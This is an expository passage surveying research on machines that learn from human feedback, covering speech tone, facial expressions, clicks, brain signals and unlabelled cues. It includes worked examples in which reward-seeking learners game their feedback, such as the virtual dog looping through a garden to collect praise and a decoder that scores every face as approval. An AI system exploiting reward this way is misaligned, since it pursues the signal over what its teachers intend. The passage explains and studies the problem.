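
*Recognition of Affective Communicative Intent in Robot-Directed Speech* (Breazeal and Aryananda, 2002) describes a program that sorted speech to Kismet into approval, prohibition, comfort, attempts to get its attention, and neutral speech. The program ignored the words and used only features of the voice such as pitch and loudness, an approach that drew on Anne Fernald's work with infants. To train it, the researchers asked two women who often looked after Kismet to express each intention, recorded them, and labelled each recording with what the speaker had meant.

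The program correctly classified 82 per cent of 371 new recordings of the same women, and it never confused approval with prohibition. Breazeal and Aryananda considered confusing the two the worst kind of mistake. A robot that takes a scolding for praise learns the opposite of what the teacher meant, which is worse than missing the lesson by taking the scolding for neutral speech. Five other women then spoke to Kismet in five languages. The program classified their strongly expressed approvals and prohibitions fairly well, but it often misread attempts to get Kismet's attention. Many of these attempts contained the robot's name, which people tended to say with the same rise and fall as praise.

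The program learned from the recordings to recognise approval, but a separate table determined how Kismet responded to it. The table gave approval a high positive value, which made Kismet look pleased, and prohibition a high negative value, which made it look sad and withdraw. As with the plugs on Turing's machine, swapping the two rows would have reversed Kismet's reaction to approval without affecting how well the program recognised it. The researchers hoped eventually to teach Kismet through approval and prohibition, but their experiments tested only whether it recognised a tone of voice.

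In an experiment by Broekens, a robot learned from a person's facial expressions using a fixed table. According to *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, his system converted each expression into a predefined number, and nine stickers on the person's face made the expressions easier to recognise. A robot that received these numbers learned significantly faster than one that didn't. But such a table doesn't work for a person whose expressions don't match it.

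### A button that gives the face its value

Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, gave the user a button rather than assigning values to expressions. Their program controlled a simulated hand that had to choose a grip of the right width for an object and then move towards it. They had artificial limbs in mind, since constant corrections would tire the wearer. Whenever the hand did something unwanted, the user pressed the button, which gave the program a reward of −5 and sent the hand back to the start. Every other step had a reward of 0.

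A camera tracked 23 points on the user's eyebrows and mouth. The program received only these points, with no information about the object or the grip, and learned a value for each action under each expression. A button press usually followed when the hand moved forward while the user looked unhappy, so that action came to have a negative value under that expression. Under the clicker's learning rule with α at 0.2, three such presses would bring the value to about −2.44. Moving forward after a smile, which brought no press, would stay at 0. The actual algorithm was more elaborate and also assigned part of each penalty to earlier steps. The program ended up switching grips until the user looked approving, and only then moved the hand forward.

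This is the same process as clicker training, with a button press in place of food. Veeriah and colleagues asked the user to express pleasure and displeasure in simple, repeatable ways, but the program would have worked with almost any set of signals. A user who winked at good grips and smiled at bad ones could have trained it equally well, as long as the button presses came at the right times.

In the hardest test, every one of the 15 rounds used a new object. The program that saw the face needed 137.4 button presses on average, compared with 623.6 for a program that saw the object and the grip but not the face. This comparison overstates the benefit of seeing the face, because the second program knew each object only by an identity number, so nothing it learned about one object could help with the next. When there were only two grips to choose from, the second program did better than the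 one that saw the face. One well-practised user produced all the data, so the experiment shows that facial expressions can replace most button presses, but not how often they would do so with ordinary people.

### Reactions from people with money at stake

People frown at robot vacuum cleaners without meaning to teach them anything. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to get machines to learn from reactions like these, without giving people a button to press or telling them to be expressive.

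The researchers solved this by recording people's reactions during a task where the good and bad outcomes were already known. Seventeen people, mostly computer science students, watched a simulated taxi drive around a grid. Each started with $12 in poker chips and paid $4 to lease the taxi for each of three sessions. The taxi earned them $6 for each passenger it picked up, and cost them $1 whenever it hit a roadblock and $5 whenever it hit a parked car. It kept switching between heading for passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, so the participants saw many gains and losses. The researchers told the participants only that they were recording people's reactions for research.

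For each pick-up or crash, the researchers had a few seconds of video and a known reward of +6, −1 or −5. They used existing software to convert the video into measurements of facial muscles and head movements, including how fast the head was nodding or shaking. They then trained a neural network to predict the reward from these measurements, penalising it for choosing the wrong reward and penalising it further if the sign was wrong. They gave it no information about the taxi, so that it would learn about reactions in general and could later predict rewards in a different task.

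The network is a *reward decoder*, a learned function that turns a cue into an estimate of the teacher's evaluation. The sign of that estimate comes from the payments. Cui and colleagues assumed that people who earn money from passengers are pleased when the taxi finds one, so they used each known reward to label the participant's facial expression. The labels would have had the wrong sign for a participant who enjoyed crashes enough to think them worth $5.

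A program uses the network to work out what each kind of object is worth from the reactions alone. There are six ways to assign the three rewards to the three kinds of object, and the program starts with all six equally likely. Suppose the taxi picks up a passenger and, from the person's face, the network estimates a probability of 0.6 that the reward was +6, 0.25 that it was −1 and 0.15 that it was −5. Two of the six assignments make passengers worth +6, and their combined probability rises from a third to 0.6. A second identical reaction would raise it to about 0.81.

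Before they trained the network, six of the researchers tried the task themselves. They watched the recorded faces next to a disguised version of the game and tried to rank the three kinds of object. Scores could range from −1 for a completely reversed ranking, through 0 for guessing, to 1 for a perfect ranking. The best researcher averaged 0.57, but the group averaged only 0.21, and one scored −0.18. Only the best did significantly better than chance, so the task is evidently hard even for people.

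The network ranked the objects significantly better than chance on sessions it hadn't seen, though these came from the people it had trained on. It tended to do worse on the same participants the researchers had struggled with. Cui and colleagues then tested it live on ten new people, with the program changing the taxi's behaviour in response to their reactions. Nine of the ten sessions earned more than random driving would have. In seven, the answer the program rated most likely would have led to the best driving, although it reached a confident answer in only three. Because of the pandemic, the ten were unpaid friends of the researchers, watching at home. With no money at stake, they had less reason to care about the taxi, which probably made the test harder.

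To test whether the network had learned something more general than reactions to taxis, the researchers showed 14 of the original participants a robot arm sorting rubbish. The arm earned them $2 for each can it put in the recycling bin and cost them $1 for anything else. The network scored how positive their faces looked throughout each of eight movements of the arm. When the researchers averaged the scores across participants, the ranking of the movements agreed well with the true one (0.70 on the same scale). The average scores ranged only from 0.045 to 0.163, so the result supports using the network to compare several attempts, but not to decide whether a single attempt was good. The network had also been trained on these participants' faces, and nobody had yet tested it on new people and a new task together.

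The recordings also showed that a fixed rule about smiles could have done badly. Participants smiled a lot, but their smiles were not strongly linked to good or bad events. Nods tended to follow good events, and frowns bad ones. Cui and colleagues point out that the finding about smiles contradicts the assumption in several earlier systems that a smile is always positive feedback, though they allow that their set-up may have been unusual.

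Some distinctions were too fine for the method. A crash that cost $5 produced much the same expressions as one that cost $1. The researchers also tried to predict from people's faces whether each of the taxi's moves was a good one, and couldn't do better than a constant guess. They suspect this is because a face often looks almost the same from one moment to the next, even when one move was right and the next was wrong. The participants also sat in a quiet room with nothing else to watch, whereas outside the laboratory the program would have to work out whether a person was reacting to the robot or to something else.

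### Praise for something the learner hasn't done yet

A learner can get the sign of every reward right and still misunderstand its teacher. In Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal's *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, 18 people taught a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. They used the mouse to send Sophie messages between −1 and +1, and the program treated each message as ordinary reward. They could also click on an object to show that a message was about it.

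The instructions described the messages as feedback, but 15 of the 18 teachers at least once rewarded an empty bowl or baking tray on the shelf in front of Sophie. Leaving an empty bowl on a shelf isn't a step in baking a cake, so these teachers were presumably telling her to pick it up. The algorithm could apply a reward only to what had already happened, so if Sophie had just turned to face the shelf, the reward reinforced that turn.

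In *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, Thomaz and Breazeal separated guidance from reward. In their revised program, Sophie pauses before each action, and the teacher can point to an object to influence what she does next. Any reward after the action changes her policy in the usual way. She also looks at the objects she is considering, and looks longer when she is more undecided, which shows the teacher when help would be useful.

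On average, 69.8 per cent of the teachers' rewards were positive, and most teachers gave more positive than negative rewards even in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly. Some told the researchers that they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Others may have given up on criticism because Sophie didn't visibly react to it. Thomaz and colleagues couldn't tell which explanation was right.

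Suppose a teacher praises 90 per cent of right steps and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and criticises the rest. If praise is worth +1 and criticism −1, a right step earns 0.8 on average and a wrong step earns 0.2, so a learner that compared single steps would learn the correct ones. But if the feedback stops once the cake is in the oven, a learner that makes 50 mistakes along the way collects about ten extra points, which is how the slow pupil in Cederborg's survey gains from a kind teacher.

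### A dog that earns more by staying out of the house

In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues examined whether people unintentionally reward detours. Thirty-nine people trained virtual dogs on a grid of three by three tiles. A dog should walk from the bottom left tile up the left side and along the top to a house at the top right, staying out of the garden on the other four tiles. Participants saw 24 different dogs take one step each, and responded to each step on a scale from an electric shock (−1) through scolding (−0.5), nothing (0) and praise (+0.5) to a few treats (+1).

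Suppose a teacher praises every step along the path, scolds every step onto a garden tile, and praises the dog for leaving the garden. A dog could then walk in a loop:

| Step | What the dog does | Response | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Follows the path | Praise, +0.5 | 0.5 |
| Up | Reaches the corner | Praise, +0.5 | 1.0 |
| Right | Follows the path | Praise, +0.5 | 1.5 |
| Down | Enters the garden | Scolding, −0.5 | 1.0 |
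| Down | Goes further into the garden | Scolding, −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Left | Returns to the start | Praise, +0.5 | 1.0 |

The dog is back where it began and has gained a point. If it went straight to the house and got treats at the door, it would earn 2.5 and the training would end. If it walked ten loops first, it would earn 12.5. A dog that wants as much reward as possible should therefore never go in.

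Whether the dog gains more by looping forever or going straight home depends on how much it discounts later rewards. If each step's reward counts 5 per cent less than the one before, looping is worth about 3.69 and going home about 2.28. If it counts 10 per cent less, going home is worth slightly more, at 2.08 against 2.04. The teacher can also remove the incentive to loop by using shocks in the garden instead of scolding, which brings the loop's total to zero, or by rewarding only the final step into the house.

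Few participants did this. The average responses to the six steps added up to +1.20, and 36 of the 39 participants gave a positive total. In a second experiment, 37 people trained a single dog over eight simulated days, and it improved steadily until it walked the whole loop on the last day. The average total was still positive, at +0.67, and 24 people gave a positive total. This average was lower partly because people gradually reduced their rewards as the dog improved, so they were adapting to the learner to some extent.

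Ho, Cushman and colleagues conclude in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* that people use rewards to communicate which actions are correct, not as incentives. Of the 39 participants, 35 thought a dog would rather have two scoldings and four praises (the responses in the table) than nothing, which suggests they didn't assume that dogs hate scolding too much to walk the loop. The researchers repeated the experiment with 80 more people, half of whom could respond only physically, for example with a shock or a biscuit, and half only with words. Nearly everybody in both groups rewarded some loop, so people didn't switch to designing incentives when they could give biscuits.

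However, people can fail to foresee a loop without intending to communicate. In the first experiment, every step involved a different dog, so nobody saw a loop happen, and most people have never had to design incentives that somebody will try to exploit. Experiments with live learners are more convincing. In *Social is special* (Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2017), some virtual dogs ran standard reward-seeking programs and turned back along the path to collect more praise, and people kept rewarding them in a way that allowed this.

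### Feedback as a comment

A program can avoid the loop if it treats feedback as evidence about which action is right. Computer scientists call one version of this *policy shaping*, because feedback changes the policy directly instead of serving as reward. In the terms of Cederborg's survey, such a program does what praise indicates instead of seeking praise.

Suppose a step is equally likely to be right or wrong before any feedback, and the teacher's judgement is correct with probability C each time, independently of her other judgements. If she has praised the step Δ more times than she has criticised it, the odds that it is right are

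(C / (1 − C))^Δ

If C is 0.8, one praise makes the odds four to one in favour. Three praises and one criticism make Δ equal to 2 and the odds sixteen to one. On the tile next to the house, one scolding for stepping down into the garden makes the odds four to one against that step. Praise the dog would get later for leaving the garden is evidence about a different step, so it gives the dog no reason to go in.

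This kind of learner can also allow for a generous teacher. If she praises 90 per cent of right steps and 60 per cent of wrong ones, and criticises the rest, her criticism is stronger evidence than her praise. Wrong steps are four times as likely as right ones to be criticised, while right steps are only one and a half times as likely as wrong ones to be praised. To make this adjustment, the learner has to know or estimate how generous she is.

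Ho and colleagues add that treating feedback as a comment would explain why people keep applying lessons after the teacher is gone. They imagine a student whose mentor praises him for short, clear sentences. If the praise were only a reward, he should drift back to his old style after graduating, much as Skinner's rats stopped pressing their lever, but he has a reason to continue if he took it as information about good writing. People also seem to expect punishment to work as a message. In *Punishment*, participants expected punishments that conveyed a message but imposed no loss to be as effective as those that did impose one.

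But a learner can misread a comment too. Ho and colleagues found that 16 of their 39 participants rewarded almost any step onto a path tile, even one that led away from the house. These participants seem to have meant that the path was a good place to be. A learner that took each response as a judgement of the step would conclude that walking towards the house and walking away from it were both correct.

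The designer of such a learner must also build in a reason to do what the teacher considers right. The sign comes from the assumption that C is greater than one half, meaning that the teacher's messages are right more often than wrong. If she had mixed up the two buttons and only 20 per cent of her messages were right, a learner that assumed 80 per cent were right would grow more confident in the wrong action with most presses.

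## A machine that learns the task and the meaning of feedback together

A program that treats feedback as a comment on its last step must also interpret steps that get no feedback. The teacher may have been satisfied or withholding praise. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) show in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback* how a program can infer which, if it already knows that one signal means "right" and another means "wrong". This inference is much harder for a program that doesn't know what any of the signals mean.

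### What silence means

Loftin's team sorts trainers by when they respond. A *reward-focused* trainer usually praises correct actions and ignores mistakes, so her silence suggests the action was wrong. A *punishment-focused* trainer usually criticises mistakes and ignores correct actions, so her silence suggests the action was right. A *balanced* trainer responds to most actions, correct or not, and an *inactive* one rarely responds.

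To see which habits people have, the researchers asked them to train an animated dog to chase rats out of a cornfield. A rat appeared every two seconds at one of 12 points around the screen, the dog ran in one of four directions, and the trainer could press a key to reward or punish it. The researchers counted 125 reward-focused trainers, 93 balanced, six punishment-focused and three inactive. (Only 169 people took part, so some were probably counted more than once.) A program that ignored silence would therefore have missed much of the largest group's feedback.

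The researchers' model of a trainer has three numbers. The chance that she misjudges an action is ε. The chance that she stays silent when she thinks the action was correct is μ⁺, and the chance that she stays silent when she thinks it was wrong is μ⁻. It follows that

P(silence after a correct action) = (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻

P(silence after a wrong action) = εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻

Suppose ε is 0.05 and the trainer is reward-focused, with μ⁺ at 0.1 and μ⁻ at 0.9. She stays silent after 14 per cent of correct actions and 86 per cent of wrong ones. If an action was equally likely to be right or wrong beforehand, her silence makes the odds about six to one that it was wrong. Swapping the two μ values gives a punishment-focused trainer, whose silence favours the action being right by the same odds. If both values are 0.1, she is silent equally often after right and wrong actions, so her silence carries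 no information.

A program can infer these habits from situations where it has already learned the right answer. Say the trainer rewarded the dog all three times it ran left towards a rat on the left, and did nothing the four times it ran another way. With the numbers above, a reward-focused trainer is over 5,000 times as likely as a balanced one to produce this record. If a rat then comes from the top and the trainer doesn't respond to the dog's first move, the program can treat the silence as criticism.

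In the first of two user studies, a program that assumed the trainer had particular habits learned the whole task in 53 per cent of sessions, compared with 17 and 19 per cent for two programs that treated feedback as numerical reward. In the second study, which recruited only from dog-training forums, a program that inferred the trainer's habits learned the whole task in 50 per cent of sessions, compared with 23 per cent for the program that assumed them.

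A program that misinterprets a trainer's silence can do worse than one that ignores it. Loftin and colleagues also used simulated trainers in a grid world with 192 possible tasks. When the trainer was reward-focused, a program that inferred the trainer's habits needed an average of 69 steps to identify the task, and one that assumed the trainer was balanced needed 153. A program that assumed the trainer was punishment-focused usually never identified the task, because it interpreted silence after each mistake as approval.

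The program uses the explicit rewards and punishments to infer whether a trainer's silence is positive or negative. In a task with only two possible moves, a reward-focused trainer who always pressed the wrong key would look exactly like a punishment-focused trainer who wanted the opposite move. The program would then also misread her silence, taking it as approval when she meant disapproval.

### Labelling the signals once for every possible task

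Grizou (2019), in *An intriguing AI paradigm*, asks whether you could learn chess from somebody speaking French if you knew neither chess nor French. You would need to understand her to learn the rules, which you would already need to know to work out what she was saying. Engineers usually avoid this problem with a *calibration* phase, collecting signals whose meaning they already know. The session in which people watched a taxi gain and lose their money was one such calibration.

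In *Interactive Learning from Unlabeled Instructions* (2014), Grizou, Iturrate and colleagues skip calibration and give the program a list of tasks the teacher might have in mind. For each task, the program labels every signal so far with what it would mean if that were the teacher's task. If the goal is the top left corner, the signal after a step towards that corner should mean "correct", and the signal after a step away should mean "wrong". A different goal gives some of the same signals different labels.

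The program then tests how well each set of labels fits. It sets one signal aside, learns from the rest what "correct" and "wrong" signals look like under those labels, and calculates how well this predicts the signal it set aside. It repeats the test for every signal. Approvals and disapprovals look different, so the predictions are good when the true task's labels separate them and worse when a false task's labels mix them. When one task scores at least nine times as high as each of its rivals, the program selects it as the teacher's intended task and carries it out.

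The teacher can use any two kinds of signal, as long as she uses them consistently. But a task's score is the same whichever of its two piles is labeled "correct", because swapping the labels leaves the predictions equally good. The program can learn the sign only because the tasks on its list agree about some moves and disagree about others.

### The T-shaped maze

Grizou's team illustrates this with a T-shaped maze. The robot knows that the teacher wants it to reach one end of the top bar, but not which end. She wants the left one. Suppose she says "mip" after a correct move and "tog" after a wrong one, and the robot has never heard either word.

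| Move | Teacher's word | If the goal is on the left | If the goal is on the right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left along the top | mip | correct | wrong |
| Right along the top | tog | wrong | correct |
| Up the trunk | mip | correct | correct |
| Down the trunk | tog | wrong | wrong |

After the first two moves, the robot can't choose between the goals. Either the goal is on the left and "mip" means correct, or it is on the right and "mip" means wrong. More moves along the top would leave the same two possibilities.

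In the trunk, though, going up is correct whichever goal the teacher has in mind, because both goals lie at the top. She said "mip" when the robot went up, so "mip" must mean correct. She also said "mip" when the robot went left, so the goal is on the left. If it were on the right, "mip" would have meant correct in the trunk and wrong on the top bar.

A simple calculation shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose the robot allows for a teacher who says the wrong word a tenth of the time, and starts out thinking that each word is equally likely to mean "correct". After the two moves along the top, both goals give the words it heard a probability of 0.41. After all four moves, the left goal gives them a probability of about 0.328 and the right goal 0.0081, so the left is about forty times as likely. (The researchers found that a similar calculation worked poorly for signals that overlap, such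 as brain activity, which is why their program tests predictions instead.)

A robot that already understood the teacher would have no reason to explore the trunk, because moves there don't distinguish the goals. A robot that doesn't understand the teacher needs to move both in the trunk and along the top. The program therefore prefers moves for which its most likely tasks predict different signals. After a few moves along the top, going down the trunk is wrong under either goal, but one goal predicts that the teacher will say "mip" and the other predicts "tog", so the program tries the trunk. If it had started in the trunk, it would next try the top.

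### Twenty-five goals and recorded brain signals

The main experiments used a five-by-five grid in which any cell could be the goal. The agent could move in four directions or stay where it was. No move on this grid is as clear as a step in the trunk, because each is right for some goals and wrong for others. Even staying put is right if the agent has reached its goal. The program has to find the one goal that explains the whole history.

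Grizou and colleagues first generated artificial signals in two clusters that overlapped to varying degrees. They measured the difficulty of each set by how accurately a program trained on correctly labelled examples could classify its signals. When that accuracy was below 60 per cent, the self-calibrating program reached no confident answer within 500 steps. It completed an average of over 30 tasks in 500 steps when the accuracy was above 90 per cent. Later tasks go faster because the program keeps the labels it inferred from the first one. It also keeps those labels if it gets the first task wrong, but that happened only nine times in all the simulated runs.

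How the agent explored also mattered. An agent that always pursued the goal that seemed most likely at the time rarely gathered enough evidence to identify the correct one. Random moves worked quite well on this small open grid, but the researchers expect planned exploration to have a bigger advantage in a complicated maze.

They then used brain recordings from an earlier experiment in which people watched a device move on a screen and mentally judged whether each move was towards its goal. The brain responds differently to wrong moves than to right ones, and electrodes on the scalp can detect the difference. Existing systems could classify these responses with about 80 per cent accuracy, but only after 30 to 40 minutes of calibration. In one run with recordings of that quality, the self-calibrating program identified its first task after 85 steps and its second after 134, while a standard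 system with a 400-step calibration would still have been collecting examples.

The program also got the first task right every time with these recordings. Decoders calibrated for 200, 300 or 400 steps got it right in 23 to 57 per cent of runs with the poorer recordings, and in about three-quarters with the best. However, the calibrated decoders stopped learning after calibration, while the self-calibrating program kept updating at every step. A calibrated decoder that kept learning might have done much better, but the experiment didn't include one.

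Recordings also can't change in response to what the agent does. The researchers point out that people may adapt their signals if they think a robot doesn't understand them, and that brain responses can depend on how often the agent makes mistakes. The program treats each kind of signal as having the same meaning throughout.

### What happens when two tasks are opposites

Without its trunk, the maze would be a straight corridor, and the robot could never find out which end the teacher wanted. Every move would take it towards one end and away from the other, so both tasks would split the signals into the same two groups and get the same score. The robot with the cups had the same problem, because putting cups on the shelf and putting them on the floor were the only tasks it considered and the only things it could do.

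The robot could resolve the ambiguity by throwing a cup out of the window. If this is wrong under both candidate tasks and the teacher frowns, the robot can infer that her frowns mean disapproval, and so that her earlier frown about the floor meant she wants cups on the shelf. This works only because the designer's list of possible tasks includes none in which cups belong outside.

The same is true of the 25 goals. For each goal, a designer could add to the list the task of never making a correct move towards it. Each goal would then have an exact opposite, and the program could never decide between the two. *Learning from Unlabeled Interaction Frames*, a thesis on this approach, likewise assumes a limited set of possible tasks that includes the one the teacher wants. The researchers left open how symmetries between tasks affect learning more generally.

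Leaving the teacher's real task off the list can be worse than including its opposite. Suppose she wants the robot at the foot of the trunk, but the robot still considers only the two ends of the top bar. She says "tog" when it goes up and "mip" when it goes down. Both goals on its list require going up, so it concludes that "tog" means approval, when she means disapproval. Her feedback is consistent, but more moves in the trunk would make the robot more confident in its mistake.

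The program also assumes that the teacher judges each move by whether it is right for reaching the goal. The people who rewarded virtual dogs for stepping onto any path tile, even in the wrong direction, did not judge moves this way. With such a teacher, the labels for the true task would be wrong for some moves, and another task might fit her signals better.

Some programs that let people spell with brain signals rely on a different assumption, that only one event in six produces a particular brain response. This helps them tell the two kinds of signal apart. Grizou's team couldn't use this method because the grid doesn't guarantee any fixed proportion of right and wrong moves. The assumption resembles the one in interaction-grounded learning that random actions usually fail.

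### Instructions that the robot doesn't understand

A robot that already receives reward can learn what a new signal means without a list of possible tasks. *Interactively Shaping Robot Behaviour with Unlabeled Human Instructions* (Najar, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2020) describes a teacher who uses gestures to tell a robot what to do next. The robot knows that a gesture is an instruction, but not which action it stands for. It learns the task from a built-in reward function, from right-or-wrong feedback it already understands, or from both.

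Whenever the outcome of an action changes the robot's preference for that action in a situation, the robot makes the same change to its preference for that action given the teacher's gesture. Suppose the teacher raises her left hand at five different junctions in a maze, and each time the robot goes west and gets positive feedback that adds 0.1 to its preference. The robot now has a preference of 0.1 for going west at each junction, but 0.5 for going west when she raises her left hand. If she raises it at a sixth junction, the robot can go west without having tried anything there.

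This sped up learning and reduced the amount of teaching needed, both in simulation and with a real robot. The feedback has a fixed sign, so the robot doesn't face the ambiguity of the T-shaped maze. It can still misunderstand a gesture if two routes are equally good and it learns one while the teacher points along the other.

### How people cope with unknown symbols

People can also learn from feedback they don't initially understand. In Griffiths, Nolfi and colleagues' *Bottom-Up Learning of Feedback in a Categorization Task* (2012), 20 participants had to work out how to handle 16 objects on a screen, which belonged to four categories that each required a different manipulation. A tutor in another room could communicate only by showing six symbols, whose meanings the participants didn't know.

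*Studying the Co-Construction of Interaction Protocols in Collaborative Tasks with Humans* (Vollmer, Grizou and colleagues, 2014) reports that tutors mostly used the symbols to say "yes" or "no" or to give concrete instructions such as "shake". Learners who ignored fewer signals did better. Tutors gave more negative feedback in failed attempts, but perhaps only because those learners made more mistakes. The learners could also have solved the task by exploring the objects, so their success didn't depend on understanding the tutor.

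In Vollmer's own experiment, a "builder" sat at a table with 12 toy blocks and had to assemble a structure that only an "architect" in another room had seen. The architect watched the table through an overhead camera and had ten unmarked buttons. Each button showed the builder a different symbol, but the architect didn't know what the builder would see. Neither player received a score.

Thirteen of the 17 rounds succeeded, although the players had expected to fail. A round took 18 minutes on average. Every architect tried to express positive and negative feedback, and every builder considered those meanings. Many architects also tried to indicate colours, sizes or positions, which builders were less likely to consider. In successful rounds, the players eventually agreed on between three and four signals on average, usually "yes", "no" and "finished".

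The builder's behaviour probably made a large difference. In 14 rounds the builder settled on offering one block at a time, and 13 of those rounds succeeded. In the other three, the builder put out several blocks at once without any clear plan, and all three failed. A button press after a single block is most naturally read as feedback on that block, but after several blocks it could refer to any of them. With so few rounds, though, builders who were already confused may have been more likely to put out several blocks at once.

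In one round, the architect kept changing what the buttons meant for the first four minutes, then pressed all ten at once, apparently to ask the builder to start again. After that, the architect used only two buttons, for "yes" and "no", which the builder took until the twelfth minute to understand. When the structure was complete, the architect pressed all the buttons again, and this time the builder understood that the game was over.

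Some players also reversed the meanings of "yes" and "no" during the game. Vollmer and colleagues observed that players sometimes changed a button's meaning when they noticed their partner understood it differently. For example, an architect who sees the builder remove a block after every "yes" can start using that button for "no". The builder's reversed reading then does no lasting harm, because the architect adopts it too. Grizou's program assumes that meanings stay fixed, so it could misinterpret feedback from a teacher who switched them halfway through to help.

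These players already knew that another person was trying to help them, that the structure was flat, and that "yes" and "no" would be useful things to say. The researchers suggest that the rhythm of the exchange may also help a builder tell positive from negative feedback, but they hadn't yet tested this.

### Interfaces that calibrate themselves

Grizou later turned the method into a public puzzle, *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019), about a physical vault with a four-digit code. He would open the vault in front of an audience as often as they liked, and they had to work out the code. The vault's interface started with no preset meanings for his actions, and inferred their meaning and the code together. *Interactive introduction to self-calibrating interfaces* (2022) lets readers try a similar way of entering a PIN, first with buttons and then with points on a map, sketches and spoken words.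 In his 2023 talk *Aiming for internal consistency, the 4th pillar of interactive learning*, Grizou still said that researchers had yet to explore this kind of learning fully.

Suppose a screen colours each digit yellow or black, and a user touches one of two unmarked buttons to indicate the colour of the digit she has in mind. The colours then change and she answers again. If 3 and 7 always had different colours, the machine couldn't distinguish a user who was thinking of 3 and used the left button for yellow from one who was thinking of 7 and used it for black. An interface designer can avoid this ambiguity by choosing colours so that every pair of digits sometimes matches and sometimes differs.

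## Finding the sign without labels: interaction-grounded learning

Grizou's program can't decide between two tasks if one is the exact opposite of the other. *Interaction-Grounded Learning* (Xie, Langford and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can, if random actions usually fail. The method is meant for devices such as a prosthetic arm that adapts to its user's signals, or a smart speaker that learns how its owner expresses pleasure and annoyance. *Grounding* a cue means connecting it to reward, and the learner has to do this through its own actions because it has no labelled examples.

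Suppose the household robot can now put a cup in any of ten places, and each kind of cup has only one right place. In each round the robot sees a cup (the *context*, x), puts it somewhere (the action, a) and sees the teacher's face (the cue, y). The robot never observes her evaluation r, which is 1 if the place is right and 0 if it is wrong. It has to learn both a policy π, which picks a place for each cup, and a reward decoder ψ, which scores each face between 0 and 1.

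Xie and colleagues prove that a learner can succeed at this under three assumptions:

- The face carries some information about the evaluation. For at least one decoder, the average score after a right action, E[ψ(y) | r = 1], is higher than the average score after a wrong one, E[ψ(y) | r = 0].
- The face depends on nothing except the evaluation, so P(y | x, a, r) = P(y | r). A teacher who winces whenever the robot picks up her grandmother's china, even when it puts the cup in the right place, breaks this assumption.
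- Random actions have a low expected reward. If V(π) is the proportion of right actions under policy π, and π_bad is the policy of choosing at random, then V(π_bad) must be low. In this example it is 0.1.

### How two mistakes can look like success

The robot can't measure V(π), but it can measure the average score its decoder gives to the faces it sees. Let A be the decoder's average score after right actions and B its average score after wrong ones. Under policy π, the overall average is

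V(π)A + (1 − V(π))B

A robot that simply maximised this average could cheat by choosing a decoder that gives every face a score of 1. Xie and colleagues therefore subtract the average that the same decoder gives when the robot acts at random, which is V(π_bad)A + (1 − V(π_bad))B. The result simplifies to

(V(π) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ, where Δψ = A − B

The robot looks for the policy and decoder that make this as large as possible. The factor V(π) − V(π_bad) is how much more often the policy is right than random behaviour. Δψ is positive if the decoder tends to score approval above disapproval, and negative if it has them the wrong way round. A decoder that gives every face the same score has a Δψ of zero, so the cheat no longer pays. (The simplification works only if A and B are the same under both policies, which is why the face mustn't depend on the cup or the place.)

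The problem is that two negative numbers multiply to a positive one. A robot that mistakes frowns for approval and puts every cup in the wrong place does worse than random behaviour, but it also counts each failure as a success. The table compares this robot with one that gets everything right, assuming that the faces are clear enough for a perfect decoder and that the first robot can be wrong every time.

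| Random actions succeed | Correct reading | Reversed reading |
|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent of the time | (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9 | (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1 |
| 50 per cent | (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 |
| 80 per cent | (1 − 0.8) × 1 = 0.2 | (0 − 0.8) × (−1) = 0.8 |

These scores measure how much the robot seems to improve on random behaviour. When only one place in ten is right, the teacher frowns at 90 per cent of random placements. If frowns meant approval, random placements would already succeed 90 per cent of the time, and the robot could improve by only 10 points. If smiles mean approval, random placements succeed 10 per cent of the time, so the robot can improve by 90 points. The robot therefore interprets smiles as approval, because that interpretation allows the larger improvement.

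The same preference misleads the robot when the teacher is happy with eight of the ten places. Her frowns are then rare, so the robot concludes that they signal reward, and more data would only make it more confident of this. It therefore learns to put cups in the two places she dislikes.

The sign of the reward therefore comes from the assumption that random behaviour is usually wrong. This assumption is about the task and requires no knowledge of faces, so the same robot could learn from a teacher who tapped the table once for "yes" and twice for "no", or the other way round.

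Xie and colleagues state the condition as

(V(π\*) − V(π_bad)) · Δψ\* ≥ V(π_bad) + η

where π\* and ψ\* are the best available policy and decoder, and η is some margin greater than zero. The left side is the score of the correct reading, and V(π_bad) is the highest score the reversed reading could get. The margin matters because the robot has only a limited sample of faces. In the proof, halving η quadruples the amount of random behaviour that the robot needs before it can safely act on what it has learned.

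With only two actions, one of them right, random behaviour succeeds half the time and the two readings tie. The original robot was in this position because it could put cups only on the shelf or on the floor. If it can also throw them out of the window, random behaviour succeeds a third of the time, and the correct reading scores two thirds against one third for the other. In the previous section, the window helped because the designer had ruled out any task in which cups belong outside. Here the designer needs to know only that most of the three places are wrong, not which ones.

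### Learning to read digits from pictures of digits

Xie and colleagues tested the method on handwritten digits. The program received a picture of a digit and guessed which of the ten it was. It then received a second picture, of a handwritten 1 if the guess was right and a 0 if it was wrong, but nobody told it what either picture meant. After 60,000 random guesses, it identified digits in new pictures with 82.2 per cent accuracy, averaged over 16 runs. A program told whether each guess was right reached 85.6 per cent, and one given the correct answer for every picture reached 90.6 per cent.

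Hiding the reward therefore lowered the program's score by only about three points, less than the typical variation between runs. But the test was easy in two respects. A 0 and a 1 look very different, and with ten possible answers, a random guess is usually wrong.

Even so, the program could easily settle on the reversed reading during training. The correct reading has the highest score, but training improves the policy and decoder in small steps, and once they have moved towards the reversed reading, every small step back lowers the score. Xie and colleagues dealt with this partly by restarting training when the score stayed low. They also had the program reverse the decoder, replacing each score ψ(y) with 1 − ψ(y), if it scored more than half of the cues that followed random guesses as approval. This check builds the assumption that random actions usually fail into the code.

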